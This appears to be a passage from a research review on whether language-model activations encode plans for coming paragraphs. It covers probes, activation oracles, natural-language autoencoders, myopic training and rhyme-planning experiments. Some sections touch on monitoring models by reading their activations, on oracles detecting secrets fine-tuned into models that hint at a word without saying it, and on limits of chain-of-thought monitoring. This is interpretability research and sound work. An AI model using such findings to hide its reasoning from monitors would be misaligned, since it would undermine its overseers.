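The networks also predicted the length of the reasoning poorly on most tasks. Parity and a task about sums of number sequences were exceptions, but in both, the length of the reasoning depends on the length of the input. In the loop task, where the predictions were poor, it depends on the distance between two points, which the model has to work out.

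This disagrees with the correlations of over 0.8 for reasoning steps in Qwen2-7B. Dong and colleagues studied mostly short solutions from models without a special reasoning mode, whereas Qwen3-32B typically writes more than 10,000 characters. A long chain with false starts and corrections is harder to predict. The probes in the earlier study may also have used a shortcut like the one in parity, such as the number of quantities in the problem.

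### Measuring the horizon without a probe

A probe's accuracy depends partly on how powerful the probe is and how hard its target is to predict. Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, tried to avoid this by measuring mutual information between activations before and after the model starts to write. Activations have too many dimensions for a direct calculation, so they first replaced each set with one code from a short list:

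1. The model reads a prefix. An autoencoder compresses the activations of all the prefix tokens, at every layer but the last, into a single code, A.
2. The model continues the text. A second autoencoder compresses the final-layer activations at a later position into another code, B. Those activations determine what the model writes next at that position.
3. The researchers repeat this for many texts and count how often each pair of codes occurs together.

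The mutual information is then

I(A;B) = Σ p(a,b) · log₂ [ p(a,b) / (p(a) · p(b)) ], for all pairs of codes a and b

The mutual information between A and B is zero if they are independent. If each side has two equally common codes, and the two sides' codes match 90 per cent of the time, it is about 0.53 bits, the same as for the prompts that led to trucks or kidney disease 90 per cent of the time.

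The result depends on the number of codes and on what the autoencoders discard, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues divide each value by the largest one in the same experiment. Every curve therefore peaks at 1, and only its shape is meaningful. A flat curve shows that the prefix contains about as much information about late tokens as about early ones, though it may contain little about either.

Small models with the architecture of the smallest GPT-3 were trained on two artificial tasks. One was to continue sentences generated from a set of grammar rules. On this task, the prefix had the most information about the first new token, and the amount fell to about a fifth by ten tokens later. A larger model with 0.3 billion parameters showed the same rapid decline.

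In the other task, the prompt listed the connections in a graph in random order, and the model had to write a path from a fixed start to a fixed goal. The paths had four or six points, including the start and goal. The values stayed fairly high throughout the path. In the four-point paths, the prefix had more information about the second intermediate point than about the first. The researchers suggest that the model may work backwards from the goal, as a person might.

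Each graph contained two correct paths, so Ustaomeroglu and colleagues could check whether the activations also encode the path the model doesn't take. Using only problems the model had solved, they measured the prefix's mutual information with the unused correct path and with a decoy path that shared no points with the correct ones. The ratios below are averages, and a ratio above 1 means the prefix had more information about the unused path than about the decoy. Some models had learned to predict one token at a time and others several at once.

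| Training | Ratio, short paths | Accuracy, short paths | Ratio, long paths | Accuracy, long paths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One token at a time | 7.60 | 92% | 1.45 | 60% |
| Several tokens at once | 6.29 | 88% | 1.82 | 85% |

All four ratios are above 1, so the prefix activations contained some information about a correct answer that the model never wrote. The decoy's connections were also in the prompt, so copying the prompt can't alone explain the difference. But the ratios don't measure how much of the unused path the activations contained, and one or two of its points might be enough to raise a ratio above 1.

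The finding also gives some support to the idea that activations just before a fork in ordinary text encode both continuations, such as the hotel and hole versions of Billy's story. But the finding comes from small models that had learned a single puzzle.

### Predictability as the model's own text accumulates

The experiments so far treat the horizon as fixed for each task. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026) found in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning* that the horizon can change as a model writes. They asked Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B to guess the heights of random British adults, one number after another. Each model wrote 69 sequences of 60 guesses by greedy decoding, with a different starting number each time. The researchers then fitted linear regressions to predict a later number in the sequence from the activations at one token.

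Averaged over the sequence, the regressions explained much less of the variation as the distance grew. The researchers then fixed the distance at eight tokens, which reaches the third upcoming number when counted from a comma, and moved the starting point along the sequence. The share of variation explained rose to nearly 0.8 for Llama and close to 1 for Qwen as the model generated more numbers.

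Yan and colleagues explain this with a Bayesian model. People wrote the prompt, and human text differs slightly from the text a language model produces. The language model is therefore unsure at first which response fits, and relies on general expectations from its training. As its own output fills the context, it becomes less uncertain and its plan changes. Early activations would then reflect a plan that the language model later revises, so they would predict later text poorly even though it was planning throughout.

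A simpler explanation may be that the guesses settled into a regular pattern, since greedy decoding often leads to repetition. The third number ahead could then be predicted from the last few numbers. Running the same regressions on the preceding numbers instead of the activations would test this. The near-perfect values also need caution because each regression at a single point in the sequence had 69 examples and several thousand inputs. The paper describes the results as goodness of fit and mentions no separate test sequences. Overfitting could make all the values too high, although it wouldn't obviously explain why they rise.

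A second experiment gave the models 64 numbers from a normal distribution and asked for more. When the true mean was 10, Llama's first number averaged −1.9. When Llama saw 64 of its own earlier numbers instead, the average was 9.4. This fits the theory, but the change was small for Qwen and not statistically significant in any of its seven comparisons. The experiment is also only indirect evidence about plans, because it measures bias in the output.

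### Why the horizons differ

The results are easier to compare side by side:

| What the decoder predicts | How far ahead it works | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Exact tokens in ordinary text | At least two tokens, the farthest distance with a baseline | Pal and colleagues |
| Exact tokens in a chain of thought | Two tokens, and longer where the reasoning follows a pattern | Xu and colleagues |
| The answer to a parity problem | Not until the model has counted the last digit | Xu and colleagues |
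| Activations in grammar-generated text | Down to a fifth of the initial value after ten tokens | Ustaomeroglu and colleagues |
| Activations along a path in a graph | The whole path | Ustaomeroglu and colleagues |
| Guesses of people's heights | Falls with distance, but improves later in the sequence | Yan and colleagues |
| Length, story character and other general properties | The whole response | Dong and colleagues |

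Exact words quickly become unpredictable because small uncertainties add up. Even a decoder that was right about each token 90 per cent of the time would get ten in a row right only about 35 per cent of the time. A single extra word can also spoil an otherwise good prediction. "Monster trucks have huge tyres" and "Monster trucks usually have huge tyres" make the same point, but "usually" shifts every token after it to a later position.

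A general property doesn't have this problem, since it stays the same across many wordings. If every likely version of the paragraph is about trucks, a decoder can predict that topic without being able to predict any of the sentences. An event in a story is more specific than a topic but less specific than a word, so how far ahead it can be predicted should fall somewhere between the two.

Activations predict further ahead in structured tasks because these tasks leave fewer possible continuations. Once the model has read the graph, only two paths are correct, so a single bit specifies which one it will take. In grammar-generated text, each new token creates further choices, and the prefix soon provides little information about which ones the model will make.

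Parity shows that an answer can be impossible to decode in advance even when there are only two possibilities. The prompt determines which answer is right, but a model can't represent the answer before computing it. Each token passes through a fixed number of layers, which limits how much the model can compute before it starts writing, and both of Xu's models did little better than chance on parity when they had to answer without reasoning. Like the paragraph copied from the prompt, the answer is determined but not decodable, in this case because the model has to write out its reasoning to compute it.

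### Ordinary paragraphs

Some paragraphs require a calculation of that kind, though most don't. If the next paragraph will work through a budget and end with the total, the boundary state may encode that a calculation is coming and roughly how long it will be, but not the total. The same could be true of an argument's conclusion if the model has to write the intermediate steps to reach it.

For an ordinary descriptive paragraph, like the monster truck one, these studies suggest that the topic, approximate length and kind of text should be the easiest to decode at the double newline. Exact wording can probably be decoded only a few tokens ahead. The order of the points falls somewhere between these in difficulty, but none of these experiments tested it. The grammar task may underestimate how far ahead activations predict in such a paragraph, because the task's sentences have no topic that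 continues from beginning to end.

*Internal Planning in Language Models* also includes one analysis of natural text, using an eight-layer model trained on web pages. The activations of the most recent 16 tokens contained more information about the model's next word than those of earlier blocks of tokens, and most of that information came from the last token alone. This gives some support for reading activations at the boundary token, though the analysis measured information about the next word, not the paragraph.

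The paragraph's position in the document may also matter. If Yan and colleagues are right, activations at the double newline before the tenth paragraph should predict more than those before the second, because the model has written more of the context itself. But a reader would also find the tenth paragraph easier to guess after reading nine others. Pooling all the boundaries in a document would hide any difference between early and late ones. An experiment that separated them would need a text-only predictor at each boundary to show whether the activations add anything to what the text already predicts.

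## Whether activations say more than the text that came before

Most decoders so far have been compared only with random guessing or with text generated from an empty prompt, and anyone who had read the prompt could beat those baselines. To show that activations reveal more about a paragraph than the preceding text does, a probe would have to predict the paragraph better than a good reader of that text could.

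### Control tasks and text-only predictors

A standard check in probing research deals with a different problem. A probe with many weights can memorise its training examples, so its accuracy partly reflects its own capacity and not what the activations contain. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this by training the same kind of probe on meaningless labels. Their real tasks concerned words, such as identifying the part of speech. For the control task, they assigned each word a random label and kept it the same wherever the word appeared. A probe can do well on such labels only by memorising which word goes with which label. They call the difference between the two scores selectivity:

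selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

Suppose a large probe identifies parts of speech with 95 per cent accuracy and scores 90 per cent on the random labels, while a small probe scores 93 per cent and 60 per cent. The small probe is better evidence that the activations encode parts of speech, because its selectivity is 33 points and the large probe's is 5. *Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2022) reviews this and other weaknesses of probes.

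For paragraphs, a control task might give each prompt a random label, "truck" or "kidney", regardless of the topic it names. A large probe could learn these labels if texts from the same prompt appeared in both training and testing, and the control would reveal that. But it wouldn't show whether predicting the real topics requires the activations or only the text. A probe that finds only the topic named in the prompt might score 95 per cent on real topics and 50 per cent on random labels for new prompts, a selectivity of 45 points. A program that counted words in the prompt, without a language model, could get the same result. The control can't separate these cases because random labels are unrelated to both the text and the activations.

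A text-only predictor addresses this directly. It gets the same prefixes, the same targets and the same training examples as the probe, and the researcher compares the scores:

gain = score from activations − score from text

A positive gain shows that the model has computed something that this text-only predictor couldn't extract from the text, because the predictor is limited and has no information about how this particular model tends to continue. With a poor predictor, almost any probe will show a gain. A gain doesn't mean that the activations contain information missing from the text, since the model computes them from it.

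One demanding comparison is with a second language model that reads the same text. Zur and colleagues used Gemma's activations to predict Llama's answers, and the predictions were fairly close in accuracy to those made from Llama's own activations.

### Predicting the next event in a story

Jung, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs*, made this comparison for stories. They gave four open models with 24 to 32 billion parameters the prompt "Write a long story" and collected 500 stories from each at a temperature of 0.9. Because every story had the same prompt, the prompt can't explain why one story develops differently from another, though the earlier part of the story still can.

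Another language model, gpt-6-sol, then marked the main events in the 2,000 stories. It found 23,355, or about 12 per story, and gave each at least one of three labels:

- **Internal:** a change in a character's thoughts, feelings or motives (54.5 per cent of events).
- **Social:** a change in the relations between characters (25.8 per cent).
- **World-state:** a change in the story's outside world, such as who possesses an object (58.1 per cent).

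Three people checked 30 of the stories by OLMo, one of the four models. A majority accepted 92 per cent of the marked events as main events. The majority also accepted 29 per cent of the passages the researchers had chosen as difficult non-events, so the line between an event and a minor action is unclear. Agreement on the labels between gpt-6-sol and the human majority ranged from 0.63 for internal events to 0.85 for world-state events, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

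Jung and colleagues trained linear probes on the activations at the end of each event to predict the labels of events that hadn't started yet. They used 300 stories per model for training, 100 for choosing settings and 100 for testing. They measured average precision, which is higher when a predictor ranks the cases that have a label above those that don't. Suppose two of four upcoming events are social, and the probe ranks them first and third. The share of social events among those ranked so far is 1 out of 1 at the first social event and 2 out of 3 at the second, so the average precision is (1 + 0.67) / 2, or about 0.83. A perfect ranking scores 1, while a predictor that gives every event the same score gets the share of events that are social, here 0.5.

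For the next event, averaged over the three labels, the scores were:

| Predictor | OLMo | Qwen | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | 0.701 | 0.643 | 0.754 | 0.656 |
| One embedding of the story so far | 0.572 | 0.575 | 0.673 | 0.575 |
| Average embedding of its chunks | 0.611 | 0.602 | 0.660 | 0.567 |
| Embedding of the last three sentences | 0.622 | 0.609 | 0.653 | 0.590 |
| Frequencies of words and word pairs | 0.539 | 0.542 | 0.608 | 0.528 |
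| Length so far | 0.541 | 0.520 | 0.590 | 0.513 |
| Same score for every case | 0.472 | 0.430 | 0.473 | 0.466 |

The activations did best in all four models. Jung and colleagues had chosen the embeddings of the whole story so far and of its chunks as their main text predictors. The activations beat the better of the two by 0.090 in OLMo, 0.041 in Qwen and 0.081 in both Gemma and Mistral, and all four differences were statistically significant. When the last three sentences are considered as a text predictor, the lead narrows to 0.079 in OLMo, 0.034 in Qwen and 0.066 in Mistral, but it does not narrow in Gemma.

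Most of what the probes predicted could also be predicted from the text. The best text predictor in each column achieves between 65 and 84 per cent of the improvement that activations made over giving every case the same score. Even the length predictor, which uses only the number of sentences and tokens the model has written, achieves 25 to 42 per cent, because certain kinds of event are more common near the end of a story.

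### Beyond the next event

The types of later events were also decodable. The activations beat the constant score for at least the next four events in every model, and for the next nine in Gemma. The average story has about 12 events, so this would count as lookahead over much of a story by the standard of the studies that compared their probes only with chance.

The activations clearly outperformed the text only in predicting the next event. For the second event ahead, they beat the better main text predictor by only 0.008 to 0.027, never significantly. By the fourth, they did worse than text in every model except OLMo. For the fifth event ahead in Mistral, text predicted the labels better by 0.057.

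Activations had no significant lead over the preceding text, so being able to decode a distant event from activations is weak evidence of a plan. If two characters in a story are enemies, for example, a later social event is likely, and a reader can infer this from the text alone. The result doesn't prove that activations and text are equally informative, because there were only 100 test stories per model, and for the second and third events in OLMo, the confidence intervals only just included zero.

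Even the lead for the next event covers a short distance, since events were on average 344 characters, or roughly 60 words, apart. The probes may therefore be detecting what the next few sentences will contain, which is not far beyond the range where earlier studies could decode individual words. A label such as "social" also specifies very little about the event, because it covers both a wedding and a betrayal.

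The text predictors had some disadvantages. The embedding model had to summarise up to several thousand tokens in 3,072 numbers and wasn't trained to predict how stories continue, while the model that produced the activations was. Jung and colleagues acknowledge that stronger text predictors remain untested. One option is to have Gemma read OLMo's stories and train probes on Gemma's activations. If those probes predicted OLMo's next events as well as probes on OLMo's own activations did, the lead would reflect a general ability to interpret text rather than anything particular to OLMo.

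Jung and colleagues also looked at whether the activations' lead over text changes as a story goes on, which would bear on Yan and colleagues' idea that models become more predictable as their own text accumulates. The significance test couldn't have detected a change. With 1,300 comparisons, the smallest p-value had to be below 0.05 / 1,300, or about 0.00004, for any result to be significant. But with 10,000 random resamples per comparison, the test couldn't produce a p-value below about 0.0001. Jung and colleagues point this out and don't treat the lack of significant results as evidence.

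### Steering towards social events

Jung and colleagues tested whether a direction that predicts social events can also cause the model to write about them. They converted the weights of the social-events probe into a direction in activation space, then added it to the residual stream at one layer, from the last token of the prompt through every token the model wrote. They tried strengths between 1 and 32 times the normal variation of the activations along that direction, and also tried subtracting it.

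In OLMo, with 100 stories per condition, the share of social events moved as intended at the two highest strengths. At 16 times the normal variation, adding the direction raised the share by 17 percentage points and subtracting it lowered the share by 24. At 32 times, the changes were 26 and 33 points. A random direction of the same strength lowered the share by 7 to 8 points, so part of the drop from subtracting may come from disturbing the model in any direction.

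The steering wasn't very selective. At a strength of 16, adding the social direction also reduced the share of internal events by 7 points and of world-state events by 10. At 32, the stories started to get worse, and 7 of the 100 contained no events.

The same method failed in Gemma, although its next social event could be decoded about as well as OLMo's (average precision 0.67 versus 0.68). In a pilot with 30 stories per condition, both adding and subtracting the direction at a strength of 8 lowered the share of social events. Most of these stories had broken down, and at higher strengths no story contained any events. A different layer or smaller steps in strength might have worked better, and two models are too few to tell whether Gemma or the method caused the failure.

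Even in OLMo, the intervention ran through the whole story, so it doesn't show that the activations at the end of one event determine the next event. Patching at a single point would test that more directly. The annotations are also somewhat uncertain, because nobody checked the labels of the steered stories by hand, and the human check of the original stories covered only OLMo.

### Predicting paragraphs from sentence embeddings alone

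Jung's text predictors worked on short labels, but a text-only counterpart to ParaScopes would have to predict a whole paragraph. An exploratory experiment posted to an online forum came close to this. Its dataset had a million prompts, each with up to 19 paragraphs that Llama 3.2 3B wrote in response at temperature 0. SONAR, the autoencoder ParaScopes uses, turned every prompt and paragraph into a vector. A network then predicted the vectors of later paragraphs from the earlier ones, without access to Llama's activations.

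Vectors predicted from the prompt alone had an average cosine similarity of 0.53 to the real ones. A network 48 times larger reached only 0.54. The similarity was much higher for the first paragraph than for the rest, at 0.78, apparently because the first paragraph was often a title already given in the prompt.

The 0.53 looks almost identical to the 0.55 that the linear map in ParaScopes achieved from the boundary state, which would suggest that Llama's activations add next to nothing. But the two numbers measure different things:

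| | Sentence-embedding predictor | Linear map in ParaScopes |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 0.53 | 0.55 |
| Similarity measured in | SONAR's vectors | A Qwen3 embedding model's vectors |
| What it compares with the original | The predicted vector | Text decoded from the predicted vector |
| Paragraphs scored | Up to 19 after the prompt | The next one |
| Llama's temperature | 0 | 0.3 |

The two embedding models may also score unrelated texts quite differently. In ParaScopes, texts from an empty prompt scored 0.20, but the forum experiment gives no such baseline for SONAR. If any two paragraphs by Llama had a SONAR similarity of 0.4, a score of 0.53 would be unimpressive.

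For most positions, the embedding predictor scored higher than Llama did when it generated the document again at a temperature of 1. The comparison favors the predictor, so the higher score doesn't show that it captures Llama's plans better than Llama does. Like the map in ParaScopes, the predictor can predict an average of the likely paragraphs, which a fresh sample can't do. The scoring also matches paragraphs by number, so if the new document has one extra heading, every paragraph after it is compared with the wrong one.

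A fair comparison would be simple, because both methods predict SONAR vectors for paragraphs written by the same model. One could give the embedding network everything up to a double newline, give the linear map the activations there, and score both predicted vectors against the paragraph that follows.

### Asking questions about activations

The probes and decoders discussed so far return labels, vectors or continuations. Newer decoders answer questions about activations in words, so a researcher could in principle insert a boundary state and ask what the next paragraph will be about. This approach began with LatentQA, in which Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) trained one language model to answer questions about another's activations.

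Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended it to more varied training. Their oracle is a fine-tuned copy of the model it examines. Its prompt contains a question and some placeholder tokens, and after the oracle's second layer the researchers add a saved activation v to the oracle's own activation h at each placeholder:

h_new = h + |h| · v / |v|

The scaling gives the added vector the same length as h, whichever layer v came from. The training set had about a million examples of three kinds: questions about a model's instructions, yes-or-no questions about a text, and tasks in which the oracle had to predict up to 20 tokens before or after the position the activations came from. Predicting later tokens resembles Future Lens, with a whole language model as the decoder.

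*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) removed the need for questions with known answers. In this method, developed at Anthropic, one model describes an activation in words and a second model rebuilds the activation from the description alone. Both models are trained to make the rebuilt activation match the original, and the rebuilt activations account for 60 to 80 per cent of the variance. A description must therefore contain much of what the activation encodes, or at least enough for the second model to infer it.

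In one of their examples, Claude Opus 4.6 has read "He saw a carrot and had to grab it" and is about to write a rhyming line. The descriptions at the newline mention "rabbit" several times. One would hope for this sort of result at a paragraph break, but a person who read the line and knew the next one had to rhyme might also think of a rabbit.

The descriptions also contain invented quotations and other details. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about general themes were more often true than specific claims, and that a claim was more reliable if it recurred at neighbouring tokens. Before the main training, they trained both models on summaries of the text up to the chosen token. The describing model therefore first learns to summarise the preceding text, which makes the comparison with a text reader especially important. They acknowledge that a language model given the full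 input would probably do well on all their tests of how informative the descriptions are.

### Whether the answers come from the activations

*Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* is the most detailed critique of these decoders. It calls information privileged if it is available from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. On six sets of factual questions, such as a country's currency, a LatentQA decoder for Llama scored 0.64 on average, and Llama also scored 0.64 when it read the question and the input text. For Ministral, a model of similar size, the decoder scored 0.61 and reading the text scored 0.68.

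The study then trained a model to reconstruct the input text from the activations and had Llama answer from the reconstruction. On several question sets, these answers were about as accurate as the decoder's. A decoder could therefore do well by recovering the text and answering from it, which later papers call text inversion.

To test whether a decoder's answers come from the activations or from its own training, the study fine-tuned a model on facts about invented people, such as their favourite drinks, that no other model could already have learned. Decoders given this model's activations answered none of the questions about these people correctly. When only the decoder had learned the facts, it answered 12 to 50 per cent of the questions correctly, and those answers must have come from its own training.

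Karvonen and colleagues got a better result for hidden knowledge. They tested their oracle on models fine-tuned to keep a secret, for example to hint at a word without saying it. From texts that didn't contain the word, the oracle named it 21 per cent of the time, compared with 4 per cent for the best earlier method that used internal states. The word exists only in the fine-tuned weights, so the oracle can't have found it by reconstructing the text.

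But success with planted secrets doesn't show that an oracle detects subtler differences. In *Current activation oracles are hard to use*, Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026) collected 54 short pieces of reasoning, such as "That means we only need to". A model had written each piece both when its problem was complete and when the problem lacked a necessary fact. The words were the same, but the model's internal state should have differed. For 53 of the 54 pieces, the oracle gave the same answer for both versions of the problem, and it never identified the missing fact.

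This test resembles a paragraph break, where the token is also the same in every text. It suggests that an oracle of this kind might miss what a boundary state contains about the next paragraph. When Jakkli and colleagues changed an earlier step in a model's reasoning, the oracle sometimes changed its explanation to fit, but in every such case it repeated a keyword that appeared just before the tokens it was reading.

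Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues later tried to make text inversion less useful. For *Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026), they had Claude Sonnet 4.6 split a model's chain of thought in two and write a question about the second part. The question had to be hard to answer from the text of the first part but plausibly answerable from its activations. This is very close to asking about the next paragraph at a double newline. Training on these questions raised the oracle's score on their benchmark from 0.24 to 0.31, and further changes raised it to 0.44 (scores are adjusted so that chance is zero). The method depends on Sonnet's judgement of what a reader could work out, so some questions may still be answerable from the text.

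*Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) uses a stricter control, keeping the text the same and changing the model. It gives identical messages to three copies of one model, each fine-tuned to hint at a different secret word, and the same decoder produces a different answer for each copy. Text inversion can't explain the differences because the text is the same. A similar test for paragraphs could fine-tune one copy of a model to begin every truck paragraph with engines and another to begin with safety rules, then check whether a decoder can tell the copies apart from their activations at the double newline.

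*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) argues that reading activations can beat reading the transcript only for information the input doesn't contain, such as a fine-tuned secret. A model's ordinary tendencies are also in its weights, so they could give activations a similar advantage. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) seems to contradict the first paper's claim. In its experiments, Qwen3-8B answered questions about the writers of various texts, including which of nine native languages an English essay's writer spoke. For almost every wording of the question, Qwen was more accurate when given descriptions of its own activations than when given the text itself.

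The essay must contain the evidence, because the activations come from the essay. But Qwen apparently extracts more of that evidence while processing the text than its answers show when it is asked directly. The two papers are compatible if one is about what a text contains and the other is about what a particular model extracts from it. A classifier trained on many essays might have closed the gap, just as a better text-only predictor might in Jung's stories.

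Readers can also do badly on questions that matter in practice. *When Reading the Chain of Thought Falls Short* introduces nine tasks about reasoning models on which both language models and human reviewers were often no better than chance. Ivanova, Tyagi and colleagues describe the tasks in a forum post, and some involve predicting a model's future actions. Bauer and colleagues trained their oracle specifically on these tasks, but it did no better than simple linear probes. An oracle has the advantage of answering open questions, but a linear probe may be at least as good for a yes-or-no question about the next paragraph.

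### When a probe finds nothing

It is also a mistake to conclude from a failed probe that the activations don't contain the information. Sometimes the fault is only in the scoring. On a test of whether a model's reasoning was flattering the user, Bauer and colleagues found that an earlier oracle was right exactly half the time, which looks like chance, but it had a strong tendency to answer "No". When they instead compared the probability it gave to "Yes" in different cases, it ranked a flattering case above an honest one 83 per cent of the time. Jakkli's group had already scored a similar test by ranking and found only 60 per cent, so a poor threshold between "Yes" and "No" doesn't explain every failure.

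A linear probe can miss information that a nonlinear one would find. Suppose one number in the boundary state is 0 before a truck paragraph, and either 1 or −1, equally often, before a kidney paragraph. If the topics are equally common, a linear probe that reads only this number can be right at most 75 per cent of the time, because a single cut-off can't separate the middle value from both sides. The square of the number would identify the topic perfectly. A small neural network could learn this, but a more powerful probe can also memorise more, so a control task is useful.

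A probe at a single token also misses whatever the model stores at other tokens. When Bauer and colleagues asked the earlier oracle why a model was about to reconsider its reasoning, its answers averaged 1.26 out of 5 with activations from only the last token and 2.10 with activations from the last 50. The higher score beat Qwen3-8B's score from reading the full text, but a decoder restricted to the last token would have made the activations look less informative than the text.

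The results for secret facts about invented people are harder to interpret. The decoders scored zero, which could mean that they are poor decoders, or that the model hadn't yet retrieved the facts from its weights into its activations at the layers the decoders read. The same ambiguity applies when a probe at the double newline fails to find the later points of a paragraph.

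## Whether the model uses the information: evidence from rhymes and grammar

If a probe finds "trucks" in the boundary state, the model may have stored the topic there for the rest of the paragraph, or it may have used it only to choose the first word. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024) call these two explanations pre-caching and breadcrumbs in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*. In pre-caching, the model computes information at one token because it will be useful at later tokens, even if it doesn't help predict the next word. Breadcrumbs are information the model computes to predict the next word that also happens to be useful at later tokens.

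Topic information at the double newline could easily be a breadcrumb, because the model needs it to predict "Monster" as the first word of a paragraph about trucks. A plan to close the paragraph with safety rules would be more like pre-caching, since it hardly affects the first word.

### Training a model that can't prepare

Training changes a model's weights to reduce its loss, which is high when the model gives the actual next token a low probability. Later tokens attend to earlier ones, so an error at one position also changes what the model learns to compute at the positions before it. If ℓ_j is the loss at position j and θ_i stands for the weights as the model applies them at position i, the training signal for position i is

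Σ ∂ℓ_j / ∂θ_i, for all j ≥ i

If the model fails to predict "tyres" in the truck paragraph, for example, training can adjust what it computes at the double newline several tokens earlier. Wu and colleagues removed this influence with "myopic" training, which keeps only the term where j = i, so the model learns to compute at each position only what helps predict the next token. It can still attend to earlier tokens and use the information there. They call the difference in loss between a myopic model and an ordinary one the myopia gap, and a large gap means that pre-caching matters.

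They first tried this on an artificial task designed to reward preparation. At each step, a small two-layer network received a random number x and the result of a biased coin flip. Depending on the flip, the right output was either x or the sum of sin(10x) over the previous ten numbers. The network would struggle to compute ten sines at once, so the best strategy was to compute each sine when its number arrived and store it for later, even though the current output didn't need it.

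Ordinary networks learned to do this, and linear probes found the stored sines. When the coin flip required the sum only 1 per cent of the time, any given sine had about a 90 per cent chance (0.99¹⁰) of never being needed. Even then, the ordinary network's loss was 0.096, compared with 1.10 for the myopic network and 1.26 for one that always answers zero. Ustaomeroglu and colleagues also found the clearest signs of preparation when the task was to find a path through a graph, which requires preparation.

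On natural text the gap was small. Wu and colleagues trained GPT-2, a model with 124 million parameters, on 4.6 million passages of up to 64 tokens:

| Training | Loss |
|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.28 |
| Myopic | 3.40 |
| No access to earlier tokens | 5.33 |

The myopic model got about 94 per cent of the benefit of reading earlier tokens (1.93 of 2.05) without learning to prepare anything for later ones. In another test, Wu and colleagues trained a new model to predict only the next token while it read the stored activations of a finished ordinary model. If the ordinary model had been giving up much of its accuracy on the next token to help later ones, the new model should have done clearly better, but its loss was only 0.02 lower. They conclude that a model of this size mostly leaves "breadcrumbs", meaning information that it computes to predict the next token and that also helps with later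 ones.

They then fine-tuned Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, and the gap grew with size from 70 million parameters upward. They took this as a sign that larger models prepare more. But the myopic versions started from models with ordinary training and had to unlearn existing habits, so some of the gap may come from larger models having more to unlearn.

For paragraphs, the short length of the texts is a more serious limitation. A 64-token text rarely has room for the end of one paragraph and most of the next, so storing a plan at a double newline would have done little to improve these models' predictions. The experiments also measure how much worse a model's predictions become on average over all tokens, and a plan that matters at only a few places in a text would barely change that average.

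### Why rhyme makes a good test

Testing whether a model uses information at a particular boundary requires content that is fixed in advance, lies some distance ahead and is easy to check. The last word of a rhyming couplet meets these requirements. The first line determines the sound of that word before the second line begins, and a researcher can check the model's rhyme with a pronouncing dictionary. The newline between the lines also closely resembles the double newline between paragraphs, because it is the same token in every poem.

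The rhyme at the end of a line usually has little bearing on the line's first word. If the newline's activations contain the rhyme and later tokens depend on that information, this looks more like pre-caching than when the activations at the start of a paragraph contain its topic.

A correct rhyme doesn't show that a model planned it. The model could improvise most of the second line, then attend back to the last word of the first line and pick any rhyming word that fits. A model that plans would already represent one or more candidate rhymes at the newline, and would choose the earlier words of the second line to lead up to one of them. Both methods can produce a good couplet, so researchers have to change the activations and see how the line changes.

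### Claude 3.5 Haiku

In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) expected to find improvisation in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They had trained a replacement for the model's MLP layers that represents the layers' activity using 30 million "features", each of which tends to respond to one recognisable concept. This let them trace which features contributed to a given word.

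After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", the model wrote "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". The researchers traced what led to the word "rabbit" and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the newline. Features at the word "it" that represent the word's sound had activated them.

The researchers then intervened at different tokens, suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding a feature for "green" that they had found in another poem. This changed the last word of the line only when they did it at the newline. The "rabbit" features also affected words in the middle of the line. They raised the probability of "like", which sets up the comparison with a rabbit. When the researchers suppressed them, the model produced a transition that suited "habit" instead.

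To see how general the effect was, the researchers injected "rabbit" or "green" at the newline in 25 randomly chosen poems. The model ended the line with the injected word in 70 per cent of cases. For example, after "The silver moon casts its gentle light", it had originally written "Illuminating the peaceful night", but with "green" injected it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

The 70 per cent result shows that a word at the newline, even one that doesn't rhyme, can direct the whole line, but not how often the model plans without intervention. The suppression experiments are better evidence on this, since they remove something the model had put there itself, but the paper describes them in detail for only one couplet. Lindsey and colleagues found features for a planned word in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, the model may not have planned, or their 30 million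 features may not have included the right word. They also say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that the examples they present are successes.

### Steering rhymes in open models

Outside researchers can't repeat these experiments, because Anthropic doesn't publish the model's weights. Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the Plan?*, tried a simpler method on 23 open models with between 1 and 32 billion parameters. They chose ten groups of rhyming words, such as those ending in the sound of "light", and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write 105 first lines for each. For every pair of groups, they averaged the activations at one token over the training lines of each group. The steering vector is 1.5 times the difference between the averages:

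s = 1.5 · (average for new rhyme − average for old rhyme)

They added this vector to the residual stream at a single token, either the last word of the first line or the newline after it, and let the model write the second line.

Steering at the last word changed the rhyme in all 23 models. In most of them, the new rhyme appeared about as often as correct rhymes did without steering. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. It had no pronounced effect in Llama 3.1 8B, which is nearly the same size as Gemma 2 9B.

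Producing the new rhyme is weak evidence of planning, because the change in effect gives the model a first line that ends with a different sound. A model that used that sound only when it reached the last word would also produce the new rhyme. Maar and colleagues therefore checked whether the words before the rhyme had changed to fit it. They removed the last word of each second line and had the model complete the line without the first line. If the earlier words fit the rhyme, the model should often produce a word with the right sound, even though it no longer has a first line to rhyme with.

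In every model, this happened more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led to the original one. For example, one couplet's second line was "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When the researchers steered Gemma 2 9B towards the sound of "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light" instead. Someone who saw only "bathed in a golden" could easily guess the last word.

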